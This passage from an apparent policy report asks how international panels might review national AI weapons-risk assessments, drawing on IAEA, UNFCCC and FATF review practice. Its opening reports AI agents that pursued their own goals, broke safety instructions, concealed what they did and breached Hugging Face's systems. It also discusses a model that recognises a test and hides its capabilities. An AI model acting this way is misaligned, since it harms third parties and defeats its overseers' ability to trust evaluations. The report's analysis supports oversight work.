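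The panel judged what had gone wrong. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". The panel considers another possibility more serious: that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. Neither the summary nor the press release assesses how well the US government had supervised OpenAI.

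This is the nearest precedent for what a review panel would do, because scientists from many countries examined one case on paper and reached conclusions about it. The panel released its brief only 26 days after Constantin's article on the technical report, though as an "advance unedited version". A panel that could review an assessment in about a month would often finish while people were still using the model.

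However, the evidence was unusually good because the panel could read METR's independent account alongside OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's did quote it. That reasoning is important evidence for any claim about what the agents were trying to do. State A's 40-page summary would not come with an independent investigation unless the agreement required one.

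The case also had a victim, Hugging Face, which had its own systems to examine and its own reasons to speak publicly. A weak test of weapons risk doesn't breach anyone's systems, so outsiders may learn nothing about it unless an insider talks or somebody uses the model in an attack. The brief therefore shows that a panel can interpret a failure once others have discovered and investigated it, but it provides little evidence that the same panel could discover a failure by reading the responsible organisation's account.

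In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies (methods its developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. A reviewer who had only the first explanation could have accepted it, because an early report can be wrong even if it is honest. OpenAI also attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only internally, the kind of model that State A's summary could leave out.

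Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel's emphasis on misalignment draws attention away from the company's responsibility and legal liability. They also object to how the panel interprets the agents' written reasoning, such as its suggestion that agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group. They argue that such text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context, so it can't establish a motive.

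They are right that a panel's choice of case influences its conclusions. A treaty could largely remove that problem by requiring the panel to review every assessment or a random sample. The complaint about responsibility is less convincing, since the panel did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and a company can be at fault while its training methods also produce agents that deceive. The dispute over written reasoning would be harder to settle, and it would recur in reviews of national assessments. If a transcript showed a model remarking that it was probably in a test before giving a poor answer about a pathogen, one reviewer might conclude that the model hid what it could do, and another that the remark meant nothing. Without running tests, the panel couldn't settle this itself, but it could ask State A's evaluator to repeat the test in a form that the model was less likely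 to recognise.

### What would have to change

No state has to give any of the three bodies its assessment. The agreement banning AI help with weapons would have to create that duty and set a deadline and a common form. Each body would then need a wider mandate and have to give up some of its present arrangements.

| Body | Who could widen the mandate | What the body would need | What would have to go |
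|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW advisory board | The OPCW's member states | Authority to judge a named state's AI assessment | The limit to chemical weapons, if the board were to cover all four kinds |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The governments that support it | Access to unpublished tests, and a procedure for states to reply | AISI's role in the secretariat, and the chair's final say over findings |
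| UN panel | The UN General Assembly | Power to put questions to a state, and a rule for recording dissent | The non-military limit for this work, and the disclaimer about agreements |

These changes could damage the work the bodies already do. Governments cooperate with the two synthesis panels partly because the panels survey research and don't judge individual governments. If the UN panel found State A's testing inadequate in March, State A might be less willing to help with the general report in May. A separate review panel, perhaps with some of the same scientists, would protect the surveys, though it would take longer to set up.

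The OPCW could take a smaller step much sooner. Its Director-General can already set up temporary working groups, and could probably ask one to describe how many participants, how much elicitation and which substitute tasks a sound test of chemical uplift requires, and what a report should disclose. The group would not judge any state, but a review panel would need such a standard before it could tell State A that its trial with 20 volunteers was too small.

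## How do IAEA peer review missions work, and how well?

Nuclear regulators already let foreign colleagues judge their work, but none of the three science panels provides this kind of review for AI. The IAEA is best known for its safeguards inspectors, but it also offers voluntary reviews of nuclear safety. In a peer review mission, foreign experts visit a country at its invitation and compare its system with agreed standards. The IAEA reviews governments through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), launched in 2006. An IRRS team reviews the regulator, the public body that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. It does not decide whether a particular reactor is safe. The closest AI equivalent would be a review of State A's national evaluator as an institution, rather than of its 40-page summary.

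### One mission, step by step

The host government requests a mission and chooses its scope. Japan's request for a 2007 mission covered nuclear power plants but left out radiation protection. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), also asked the team to look at its public information work. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) records the steps that followed.

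NISA first assessed itself, using a questionnaire based on the IAEA's safety standards. It sent the team its answers along with laws, regulations and internal documents. In February 2007, five experts spent four days in Tokyo checking whether the self-assessment was consistent and complete. They gave NISA a list of issues for the main visit and asked for more material, including examples of its decisions and evidence that it had acted on them.

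The main team visited for six days in June. The head of the French regulator led its ten outside experts, who were mostly senior regulators and came from nine countries, including China and the United States. They interviewed officials and watched NISA carry out an inspection at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station. The planners wanted the reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality", so the team also met people outside NISA, such as representatives of the nuclear industry, to check what officials had told them. NISA helped decide which outside organisations the team would meet.

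On the last day the team presented its conclusions and handed NISA a draft. The final report, dated six months later, contains recommendations, milder suggestions, and good practices that other countries might copy. The team quoted the standard behind each finding. For example, it recommended that inspectors be able to enter a plant and question people at any time, and cited the paragraph that makes inspection "a continuing activity".

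The host then works through the findings, and a team returns some years later to check progress. ISPRA, then Italy's nuclear regulator, drew up an action plan from its self-assessment before the foreign experts arrived (ISPRA, 2016). This self-review may be one of the more useful effects of a mission, because a regulator finds some of its own gaps when it has to answer a long questionnaire.

The reports don't give a score. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a team of 20 experts spent two weeks reviewing it in 2010, made two recommendations and 20 suggestions, and identified 25 good practices. The IAEA warns in its report on Japan that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of a regulator's status and that nobody should compare the numbers between countries. State B would have to read the findings and decide how serious they were.

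The IAEA also sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to examine how a company runs a particular plant. It calls acting on a team's advice "entirely discretionary" and does not treat the visit as a substitute for a full safety assessment. The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) reviews security, including computer security. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews nuclear security in Japan* describes a ten-person IPPAS team that spent two weeks in the country and visited the Mihama plant. IPPAS is an encouraging precedent for AI weapons testing because states let foreigners examine security arrangements that they would never publish.

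### Review by reading: the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, relies mainly on documents, and no team visits a country to check its report. Each member state writes a national report on how it meets its obligations. Other members read the report and send written questions, and all members discuss the reports at a review meeting, normally every three years.

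The reports have a common structure, which makes omissions easier to notice. In one of its reports, Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), goes through the treaty article by article, covering subjects such as existing plants, the law and the regulator. The meetings can also prompt a state to address a subject. After the seventh review meeting set challenges for members, the NRA responded in its next report under separate headings, including ones on international peer reviews and the regulator's independence. The IAEA also uses the findings of these meetings to plan IRRS missions, so reviewers can later ask officials in person about a question first raised on paper.

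Japan's report for the 2011 meeting shows the limits of this method. The report mentioned NISA's management system (its internal plans and procedures for doing its job) but gave no information on whether NISA had put the system into practice. The IAEA later concluded that NISA had not done so effectively by the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2007, the visiting team had found that NISA did not appear to have written instructions for all of its key tasks. A careful reader of the 2011 report could have noticed the omission and asked about it, but would have had to trust the answer.

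### What the reviewers told Japan before Fukushima

NISA was part of an agency that promoted nuclear energy, within a ministry that also promoted it. IAEA standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of such bodies. The 2007 team knew about the arrangement and still concluded that NISA met the requirement, noting that the law obliged the minister to put safety first. It suggested only that the legislation could reflect NISA's independence "more clearly in future". The team also praised Japan for improving its laws after earlier incidents, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

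The team also learned that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand. The official view was that preventive measures already made the plants safe enough, so operators prepared for worse accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to such accidents. The five matters it gave high priority in its executive summary included staffing, relations with industry and the division of work between NISA and another safety body, but not severe accidents or the inspectors' lack of access.

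On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the staff could not keep three of its reactors cool. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published in 2015 with contributions from about 180 experts, revisited several of the 2007 findings. The table compares them with what the IAEA and others found later.

| Subject | The team's advice in 2007 | Later findings |
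|---|---|---|
| Independence | NISA was effectively independent, but the law could be clearer | NISA had lacked the necessary independence in law (2015) |
| Severe accidents | Continue to develop a systematic approach | "No effective action was taken" (2015) |
| Staff rotation | Consider moving staff between jobs less rigidly | Rotation rules had limited NISA's competence (2015) |
| Management system | Continue to develop it | NISA had not put it into practice effectively (2015) |
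| Inspectors' access | Let inspectors work at any time | Inspectors still lacked free access (2016) |

The change of view on independence is the most worrying for anyone designing an AI panel. NISA's place in the ministry was the same in both reports. The 2007 team had the relevant facts and a standard that addressed this problem, but the IAEA later considered the team's assessment too generous. Perhaps experienced regulators were reluctant to tell their host government that its regulator was in the wrong ministry, though the report doesn't show whether that influenced them.

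The severe-accident advice failed in another way. The team saw the problem but chose its mildest form of criticism, and Japan did little about it. It's impossible to know whether a firmer recommendation would have changed the outcome in under four years, but the IAEA found in 2015 that staff had too little training for severe accidents. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had access to newer guidance on such accidents but had not adopted it at its reactors.

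TEPCO did make changes after an earthquake struck its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. It fitted equipment that let portable pumps inject water into all its reactors. The equipment became essential to restoring cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, although the staff had not trained enough to use it in time.

The visitors may also have misread how NISA dealt with the companies. Their impression was that it tended to overrule operators rather than listen to them, and they encouraged more mutual trust. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident described a regulator that gave way to the companies. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the inquiry's finding that NISA asked in 2006 for reports on earthquake resistance by 2009, but that TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports and privately decided to delay finishing the work until 2016. The inquiry also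 accused the utilities of lobbying to avoid or delay costly safety measures. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a regulator can be domineering about small technical details and weak on expensive upgrades. In six days of meetings, visitors would notice the domineering behavior much more easily than the weakness.

### What Japan did with the advice

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan criticised the 2007 mission for its limited scope. When the society commented, Japan had not applied for the usual follow-up visit, so nobody had to explain to a returning team why inspectors still couldn't enter plants freely.

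Japan replaced NISA with the NRA in September 2012. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports that an IRRS team in January 2016 commended the country for quickly setting up an independent regulator with more powers. The team also found that the inspection problem remained. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the same problem but that Japan never took action, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a news report on the visit.

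This time, within days of the government receiving the final report in April 2016, the NRA announced that it would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Nuclear Engineering International reports that a follow-up team came in January 2020 and found significant progress. By then Japan had a new inspection regime, but the team's leader said in comments the IAEA published that putting it into effect was one of the remaining challenges.

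Essentially the same advice had little effect in 2007 and a substantial effect in 2016. The 2016 team worded the advice more strongly, but it was also advising a new regulator in a country that had recently had a nuclear disaster. Those circumstances probably explain more of the difference than anything about the mission itself.

### Do the missions make regulators better?

One country's history can't show how well the missions work in general, and there is little systematic evidence. Measuring the share of recommendations that follow-up teams judge complete would favour the missions, because the countries that invite a team back are likely to be those that have done the work. Japan's 2007 mission would have counted only if Japan had asked for a follow-up.

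A completed recommendation also shows only that a regulator has changed a law or a procedure, which may not make its plants safer. Severe accidents are too rare to show whether countries that host missions have fewer of them than countries that don't. It is more reasonable to say that missions find real weaknesses and that governments fix some of them, often when they already have another reason to act.

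One possible remedy is to make the missions compulsory. The IAEA's safety standards don't automatically bind its members, and most countries can choose whether to invite a team. But NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* reports that European Union law requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years, and that IRRS has become their "preferred choice".

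But a ten-year rule would not have brought reviewers back to Japan between June 2007 and March 2011. A compulsory follow-up after two years might have done more, especially if the government also had to publish a reply to each recommendation. The government could still have rejected the advice, but it would have had to do so publicly.

### The case for inviting reviewers and punishing nobody

The IAEA describes its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and says it is "neither an inspection nor an audit". The argument for this approach is that officials will admit problems to colleagues who can't penalise them. If a bad report could bring sanctions, lawyers would prepare the answers, and some governments would refuse the visit.

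The 2007 mission gives this argument some support. The team learned that inspectors sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator for access, that NISA had no formal system for staff to raise concerns, and that companies had planned cover-ups of past events. Few governments would volunteer such information to an adversary. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan also reports that after an incident at Sweden's Barsebäck plant showed that the regulator's safety review had been inadequate, the regulator's director asked outsiders to examine how well it reviewed safety, and then put their advice into practice.

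Experts from rival states also take part in missions. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a 12-day mission that China requested, with experts from countries including the United States and Russia. China probably would not have accepted the same people as inspectors with the power to impose penalties.

A nuclear accident usually harms the host country first, so a government has its own reasons to want an honest review. Under an agreement banning AI help with weapons, State A would gain less from candour, because the attack that a frank admission might prevent could happen anywhere. State A already has a commercial reason to find low uplift. If State B can use the panel's verdict to accuse State A of breaking the agreement, State A's officials also have good reason to be careful about what they tell the panel.

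The agreement could partly separate the two jobs by having invited experts advise the national evaluator on its methods and having the panel judge its assessments. State A might still worry that what it told the advisers would reach the panel, so the states would have to agree in advance on what the advisers could pass on.

### An AI review would have no standards to cite

IRRS teams can tie every recommendation to a numbered paragraph that governments have already accepted as a reference. AI testing has no comparable reference. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, or even an "art", and report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Without an agreed standard, State A could dismiss even a sound statistical criticism of its trial as one group's opinion.

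Much of what an IRRS team examines has little to do with reactor physics, so states can start before they have solved the whole problem. IAEA standards require a regulator to be independent of those who promote the technology, to have enough staff and money, and to be able to demand any necessary information, even if a company considers it proprietary. These requirements could apply to an AI evaluator almost unchanged. Britain's AISI wouldn't meet the last one today, because it can't compel companies to share their models. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business, so reviewers would have to judge whether it is independent enough, a question the 2007 team answered too generously about NISA.

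Besides these institutional standards, the panel would need technical standards, such as those an OPCW working group could draft for tests of chemical uplift. An independent, well-funded evaluator can still run weak tests, and a review of only the evaluator's legal powers and staffing would miss that.

An IRRS-style mission would also be too slow to review individual models. In Japan, 19 months passed between the first information meeting in May 2006 and the final report in December 2007. The IAEA has since become faster at reporting. A team visited Japan again from January 26 to February 6, 2026, and the agency sent its report on May 6, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Three months is still long for a company waiting to release a model, but reasonable for a review of an institute that will test many models.

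## What do UN climate reviewers find in national emissions reports?

UN climate reviewers check the numbers a government has produced, whereas IAEA missions examine a regulator's powers, staff and procedures. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), each state calculates its own greenhouse gas emissions with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and experts from other countries check the calculation. These experts don't measure emissions themselves, just as an AI review panel would not test State A's model.

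The incentives are similar too. A government with an emissions target looks better if it reports a low total, just as State A gains from a finding of low uplift. But climate reviewers, unlike an AI panel, can check reports against an agreed method.

### How the review works

A country's emissions inventory lists how much of each gas came from each kind of source in each year. According to UNFCCC (2013), every developed country's inventory has had to be reviewed yearly since 2003. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended a similar review to developing countries. Its members file a biennial transparency report, which contains the inventory and describes progress towards the country's climate target. The first reports were due in December 2024.

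Each country enters its figures in common reporting tables, which have the same layout for everyone, and explains its methods in a separate document. If it has no figure for a source, it enters a code such as "NE", for "not estimated", so that readers can see the gap.

The reviewers then look for five qualities listed in PATPA's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides for officials: transparency, accuracy, completeness, consistency and comparability. An inventory is transparent if an outsider can follow how the country reached each figure, and accurate if the figures are not systematically too high or too low. A complete inventory includes every source. A consistent one uses the same methods for every year, and a comparable one uses the same methods and categories as other countries' inventories.

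In a desk review, each expert works from their own office. In a centralised review, the experts meet in one place, usually Bonn, where the UNFCCC has its secretariat. In an in-country review, they visit the officials who compiled the report. In a simplified review, the secretariat runs standard checks on the tables, without a full team, to find missing sources, sudden breaks in a series of years and unusual ratios between emissions and the activity that caused them.

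A full team sends the government written questions, discusses the answers during a review week and publishes a report with recommendations. PATPA's slides warn that answering takes a lot of time, and suggest settling open questions face to face during a visit. If a country changes a method, it is supposed to recalculate its earlier years too. Otherwise the new method could make emissions appear to fall when nothing had changed at its power stations or farms.

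Reviewers can also count missing documents against a country. A GHG Institute training course teaches them to assess an inventory on both the documentation provided and the documentation missing. State A's 40-page summary, which omits the prompts and transcripts, would do badly by that standard. But under the older yearly system, a country that filed no inventory report got no individual review. An AI agreement would have to close that loophole.

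### From adjustments to recommendations

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for developed countries, reviewers could replace a country's emissions figure with their own estimate, called an adjustment. They no longer have this power under the Paris Agreement. If a country had left out a source or departed from the IPCC's methods, the review team first asked it to correct the figure, and could make an adjustment only if it didn't. For years in which a target applied, the adjusted figure had to err on the high side, so a country usually did better by fixing the problem itself.

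A country could contest an adjustment before the protocol's compliance committee. The committee could also suspend a country's right to trade emissions permits. It suspended Greece's for about seven months in 2008, after reviewers found fault with its national system for compiling the inventory.

An AI agreement could borrow the idea of an unfavourable replacement. If State A refused to improve on its trial with 20 volunteers, the panel could treat the model as giving significant uplift until State A produced better evidence. The panel would not need to run any tests, and State A would have a reason to test thoroughly. States might not accept such a rule. Kyoto's targets applied only to developed countries, and the Paris Agreement, which applies to nearly every country, has no equivalent rule.

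Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers can only make recommendations. The UNFCCC secretariat promises in *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) that reviews will remain "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. The rules forbid reviewers from making political judgements or saying whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate.

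Some countries have promised larger emissions cuts on certain conditions, such as receiving foreign money. Under UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), reviewers may ask whether those conditions were met, but they may not assess this themselves. If the country confirms that they were, the review team proceeds on that basis.

A separate committee can consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reporting only if that country consents. In May 2026 the lead reviewers, who head the teams, were still discussing how to help the committee define the phrase.

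### Which errors can a reader find?

Most inventory figures come from one multiplication. The country takes a measure of activity, such as the number of gas wells, and multiplies it by an emission factor, which is the average amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. Suppose a country has 10,000 gas wells and uses a factor of two tonnes of methane per well per year:

10,000 wells × 2 tonnes per well = 20,000 tonnes of methane

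The table shows three ways in which the country could get this wrong.

| Error | What the country reports | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 2,000 tonnes from 10,000 wells | The total implies 0.2 tonnes per well, not the stated 2 |
| Missing source | 20,000 tonnes from wells, nothing from processing plants | The plants' row has no figure, although energy statistics show that the country processes gas |
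| Factor wrong in the field | 20,000 tonnes from 10,000 wells | Nothing unusual |

For the third error, suppose 9,600 wells do leak two tonnes a year, but the other 400 have faulty equipment and leak 50 tonnes each. The true total is 39,200 tonnes, nearly double the reported one. Yet the country has counted and multiplied correctly and followed the agreed method. An adjustment under the Kyoto Protocol wouldn't have helped, because adjustments corrected departures from the method.

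Reviewers can catch an arithmetic error by dividing each country's emissions total by the amount of activity that produced the emissions, then comparing the results across countries. But many countries use the same default emission factors from the IPCC. If a default is too low, all of those countries will be wrong by a similar proportion, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Household gas stoves are a real example. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that researchers who measured stoves in Latin America found methane emissions 6 to 19 times higher than the IPCC defaults. A reviewer could have asked how a country chose its emission factor for stoves and recommended local measurements, but could not have worked out the true factor from the tables.

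### What independent measurements found

The official figures for American oil and gas had a problem similar to the faulty wells. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the industry released 8.1 million tonnes of methane in 2015. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, put the figure at 13 million tonnes, 63% higher. Uncertainty in the two estimates doesn't explain the gap, since the researchers' range started at about 12 million tonnes and the EPA's ended at about 10 million.

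The researchers relied mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole facilities, with little or no warning to the operators. They scaled these up and compared the results with estimates from aircraft and other atmospheric measurements in nine production areas. The two sets of estimates agreed within their margins of error.

Alvarez and colleagues think the inventory was too low because its emission factors largely missed malfunctions. They cite an aerial survey of about 8,000 production sites that found at least one large visible plume at roughly 4% of them, mostly from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. When they updated the EPA's method with newer measurements of individual components, their total for production was still within about 10% of the EPA's. Repeating the official method more carefully would therefore have seemed to confirm a figure that was much too low.

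They also suspect that needing permission to measure affects the results. Measurement teams need an operator's cooperation to work on a site, and operators with low emissions are probably more willing to give it. Workers may also take more care when they know a team is coming. Uplift tests have a similar weakness if a model behaves differently because it detects the test.

By 2015, the American inventory had been subject to mandatory international review for more than a decade. The reviewers' job was to check the EPA's calculation against the agreed method, so any errors they missed were not necessarily due to carelessness.

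Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, made a broader comparison using atmospheric inversions. An inversion combines measurements of a gas in the air, taken by ground stations or satellites, with a model of winds and chemistry to estimate where the gas came from. The table gives some of the methane results, mostly for the 2010s.

| Country or group | Emissions compared | Atmospheric estimate against the national figure |
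|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Fossil fuels | 8 to 9 times as high |
| India and Pakistan | All human sources | More than 50% higher |
| European Union | All human sources | About 15% higher |
| United States | All human sources | About 10% lower |
| China | Fossil fuels | 24% to 35% lower |
| Venezuela (2010) | Fossil fuels | About a quarter as high |

The gaps run in both directions, so deliberate under-reporting can't explain all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute part of the large Gulf gap to short, very large leaks that most inventories omit. The Gulf figures were also old. Oman had reported only for 1994, Iraq for 1997 and Qatar for 2007, and the researchers estimated the years in between from the available reports. The Gulf gap is therefore better evidence of what happens without regular reporting than of what reviewers miss.

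Some gaps between national reports and independent estimates come from definitions, and a reviewer can't call a definition an error if the rules allow it. Ground-station data suggest that Canada's managed land absorbs far more carbon than the country reports. Deng and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because Canada treats forest fires as natural and leaves out both the fires' emissions and the carbon that burned forests absorb as they regrow.

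Inversions have their own errors. Their results tend to stay close to the estimates researchers start with, and they can confuse emissions from gas fields with those from nearby wetlands. Results also vary between studies. For human-caused methane emissions in China, Deng and colleagues got higher totals from ground stations than from satellites, while *Towards verifying and improving estimations of China's CO2 and CH4 budgets* found the reverse, with China's official figures inside the satellite range. For the United States, Deng and colleagues found total methane slightly below the inventory, whereas Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports that a dedicated satellite found oil and gas emissions averaging 50% above official estimates, including the EPA's.

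A large gap is therefore a good reason to question a country's figure, but it doesn't prove which estimate is wrong. The evidence from Alvarez and colleagues is stronger than most because two different kinds of measurement gave similar answers.

The IPCC encourages countries to make such comparisons but doesn't require them. Switzerland, Britain, New Zealand and Australia already include inversions in their reports. Outsiders can also make the comparisons without permission, because methane drifts across borders and satellites can observe it. A closed AI model gives outsiders no comparable evidence of how much it could help someone make weapons. Unless State A's model had open weights, State B would have no independent measurement to challenge a reviewed assessment.

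### Has review improved the reports?

Defenders of the system reply that it was meant to improve reporting gradually, and that a single wrong factor doesn't show it has failed. PATPA's slides, whose author has taken part in reviews, call the process "key in improving reporting over time". According to the slides, reviewers point out unclear passages and mismatches between the text and the tables, which the country can fix in its next report. The slides also note that countries can't carry out some recommendations because they lack the data or the money.

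Results from Deng and colleagues give this argument some support. Total methane figures from the United States, the European Union and Russia, which had faced yearly review for years, were within about 15% of most atmospheric estimates. The gaps for India and Pakistan, which had reported less often and in less detail, were above 50%. But richer countries tend to have better statistics, and Mexico's figures matched the atmospheric estimates well without yearly review. The comparison can't separate the effect of review from the effects of regular reporting and national wealth.

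A count of problems raised and later fixed would be more direct evidence. In May 2026 the lead reviewers praised the secretariat's database of issues from the new reviews, but their conclusions give no totals for issues raised or resolved. Even if most issues were resolved, most of the fixes might only have made the tables tidier.

Review can help spread a correction once somebody else has found the error. India and Bangladesh calculated methane from livestock with the IPCC's 2006 default factors. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that the IPCC's revised 2019 methods would raise the estimates by roughly 40% to 60%. A reviewer can see from the documents that a country used the older factors and suggest the newer ones. Similarly, if one laboratory showed that an elicitation method revealed much more uplift, an AI panel could check whether every other government had used it, but the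 panel would still depend on somebody doing the original experiment.

### The first reviews under the Paris Agreement

Reporting under the new system started slowly. Just over 100 countries had filed their first reports by April 15, 2025, four months after the deadline, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). Jigme's secretariat presentation, *Transparency Outlook* (2026), gives a total of 129 by February 2026.

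UNFCCC (2026) lists 82 reports that had gone through a review week by May 19, 2026: three in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. At least 47 others were still awaiting review. Of the 82 reviews, 65 involved a visit to the country and 17, including China's, were centralised. The list contains no review of the United States, India or Russia.

Writing up the results takes much longer than the review week. In a separate technical paper, UNFCCC (2026) counted 91 reports from developing countries by May 31, 2026. Roughly 50 of these countries had already had their review week, but only 16 reviews were published in the 12 months to that date. The second round of reports is due in December 2026 (PATPA, *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports*). Many governments have therefore had to prepare a second report without a published review of the first, which weakens the argument that each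 round improves the next.

A lack of qualified people doesn't seem to be the main reason. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reports that 1,700 experts had become certified reviewers. The 50 reviews of 2024 and 2025 used just over 300 people, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. But certified experts may be unable to leave their jobs for a week, and the lead reviewers want more hands-on training because a course doesn't fully prepare people for a real review.

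Money is a clearer constraint. The lead reviewers mention "financial constraints", and the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on extra funding. To stretch its resources, the secretariat reviewed four African countries together in Kigali in May 2026. The lead reviewers have also asked it to explore whether AI tools could help assess the inventory documents.

Reviewing many reports takes a lot of labour even when the method is settled. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, estimated that the older yearly reviews of developed countries took about 4,000 working days a year, or roughly 100 for each of some 40 countries. The 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 involved 225 experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* (2025), so teams averaged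 at least seven or eight experts.

If ten governments each filed assessments of five AI models a year, and each review took 100 days of work, the panel would need 5,000 working days a year, or about 23 people working full time. It would have to recruit them from a much smaller field. If every government used the same form, a small secretariat could check all the filings for gaps and inconsistent figures, as the UNFCCC does in its simplified reviews. The experts could then study a random sample and any filing that looked suspicious.

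## Does rating and listing countries, as the FATF does, improve their systems?

Climate reviewers can now only make recommendations, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, which can reduce the foreign money coming into them. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising criminal profits. Its 40 Recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The Recommendations are a standard rather than a treaty, but FATF (2026) describes a global network of more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which take part through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

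### From questionnaire to plenary

A government can avoid a nuclear safety mission by not inviting one. But the FATF evaluates all its members, and a country that joins neither the FATF nor a regional body becomes a candidate for the grey list, one of the FATF's two public lists.

The current round of evaluations began in 2024 under rules from 2022, which the FATF last amended in June 2026 (FATF 2022). Under the October 2024 version (FATF 2024), the review of documents starts at least seven months before the assessors visit the country. The country reports changes to its laws, and five or six experts, mostly from other member countries, compare the laws with the FATF's Recommendations. Other governments can report how well the country has cooperated with their investigators, which gives the team some evidence from outside the government it is assessing. About four months before the visit,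 the country sends statistics and case studies to show that its laws work. The burden of proof is on the country, so a gap in the evidence counts against it.

The team visits for roughly 13 to 16 working days and spends nine or ten of them meeting officials, banks and other businesses. It then drafts a report with ratings, and the country has four weeks to comment. Reviewers from other countries check the second draft against earlier reports, but they can't change it. The team and the country then meet again to settle as many disagreements as they can.

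At least 29 weeks after the visit, the report goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, which spends three or four hours on it. The plenary can change the report only by consensus. Governments therefore make the final decision, not the experts, but a country can't soften its report just by getting a few other members to object. An AI agreement could use the same default, so that the panel's draft would stand unless the states agreed to change it.

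The country then has three years to carry out a list of key actions. Countries with good ratings report on their own progress, while experts check the progress of weaker ones. According to FATF (2022), the new round should take six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten on average. The plenary adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 (FATF, 2025) and those on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026.

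### Laws and results

Each country gets two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, the team assesses whether the country has put each of the 40 Recommendations into law and set up the necessary institutions, and rates it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each. For effectiveness, the team assesses how far the country achieves 11 outcomes in practice, and rates each one high, substantial, moderate or low. For example, a law that makes banks report suspicious payments counts towards technical compliance, while effectiveness depends on whether the police use those reports to catch criminals.

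The methodology the FATF adopted in 2013 rates effectiveness separately from legal compliance. A country can copy a model law in a few months and never prosecute anyone under it, and a single rating for the law and its enforcement could hide that failure. In a review of AI risk assessments, a single rating could also hide weak AI tests if the country had an excellent law.

Effectiveness is harder to judge, even for the FATF. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors mostly look at what institutions produce, such as investigations, convictions and confiscated assets. An AI panel would have a similar problem. The absence of an attack would be weak evidence that State A's testing works, because attacks with such weapons are rare and an attacker could use another country's model. The panel could learn more from cases in which the evaluator found a dangerous capability and someone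 then fixed the model or delayed its release. If there were no such cases, the tests might be weak or the models might be safe, and the panel would need to examine the tests to tell which.

### On and off the grey list

The FATF considers a country for the grey list if its ratings meet any one of four conditions.

| Ratings | Condition |
|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 15 or more rated non-compliant or partially compliant |
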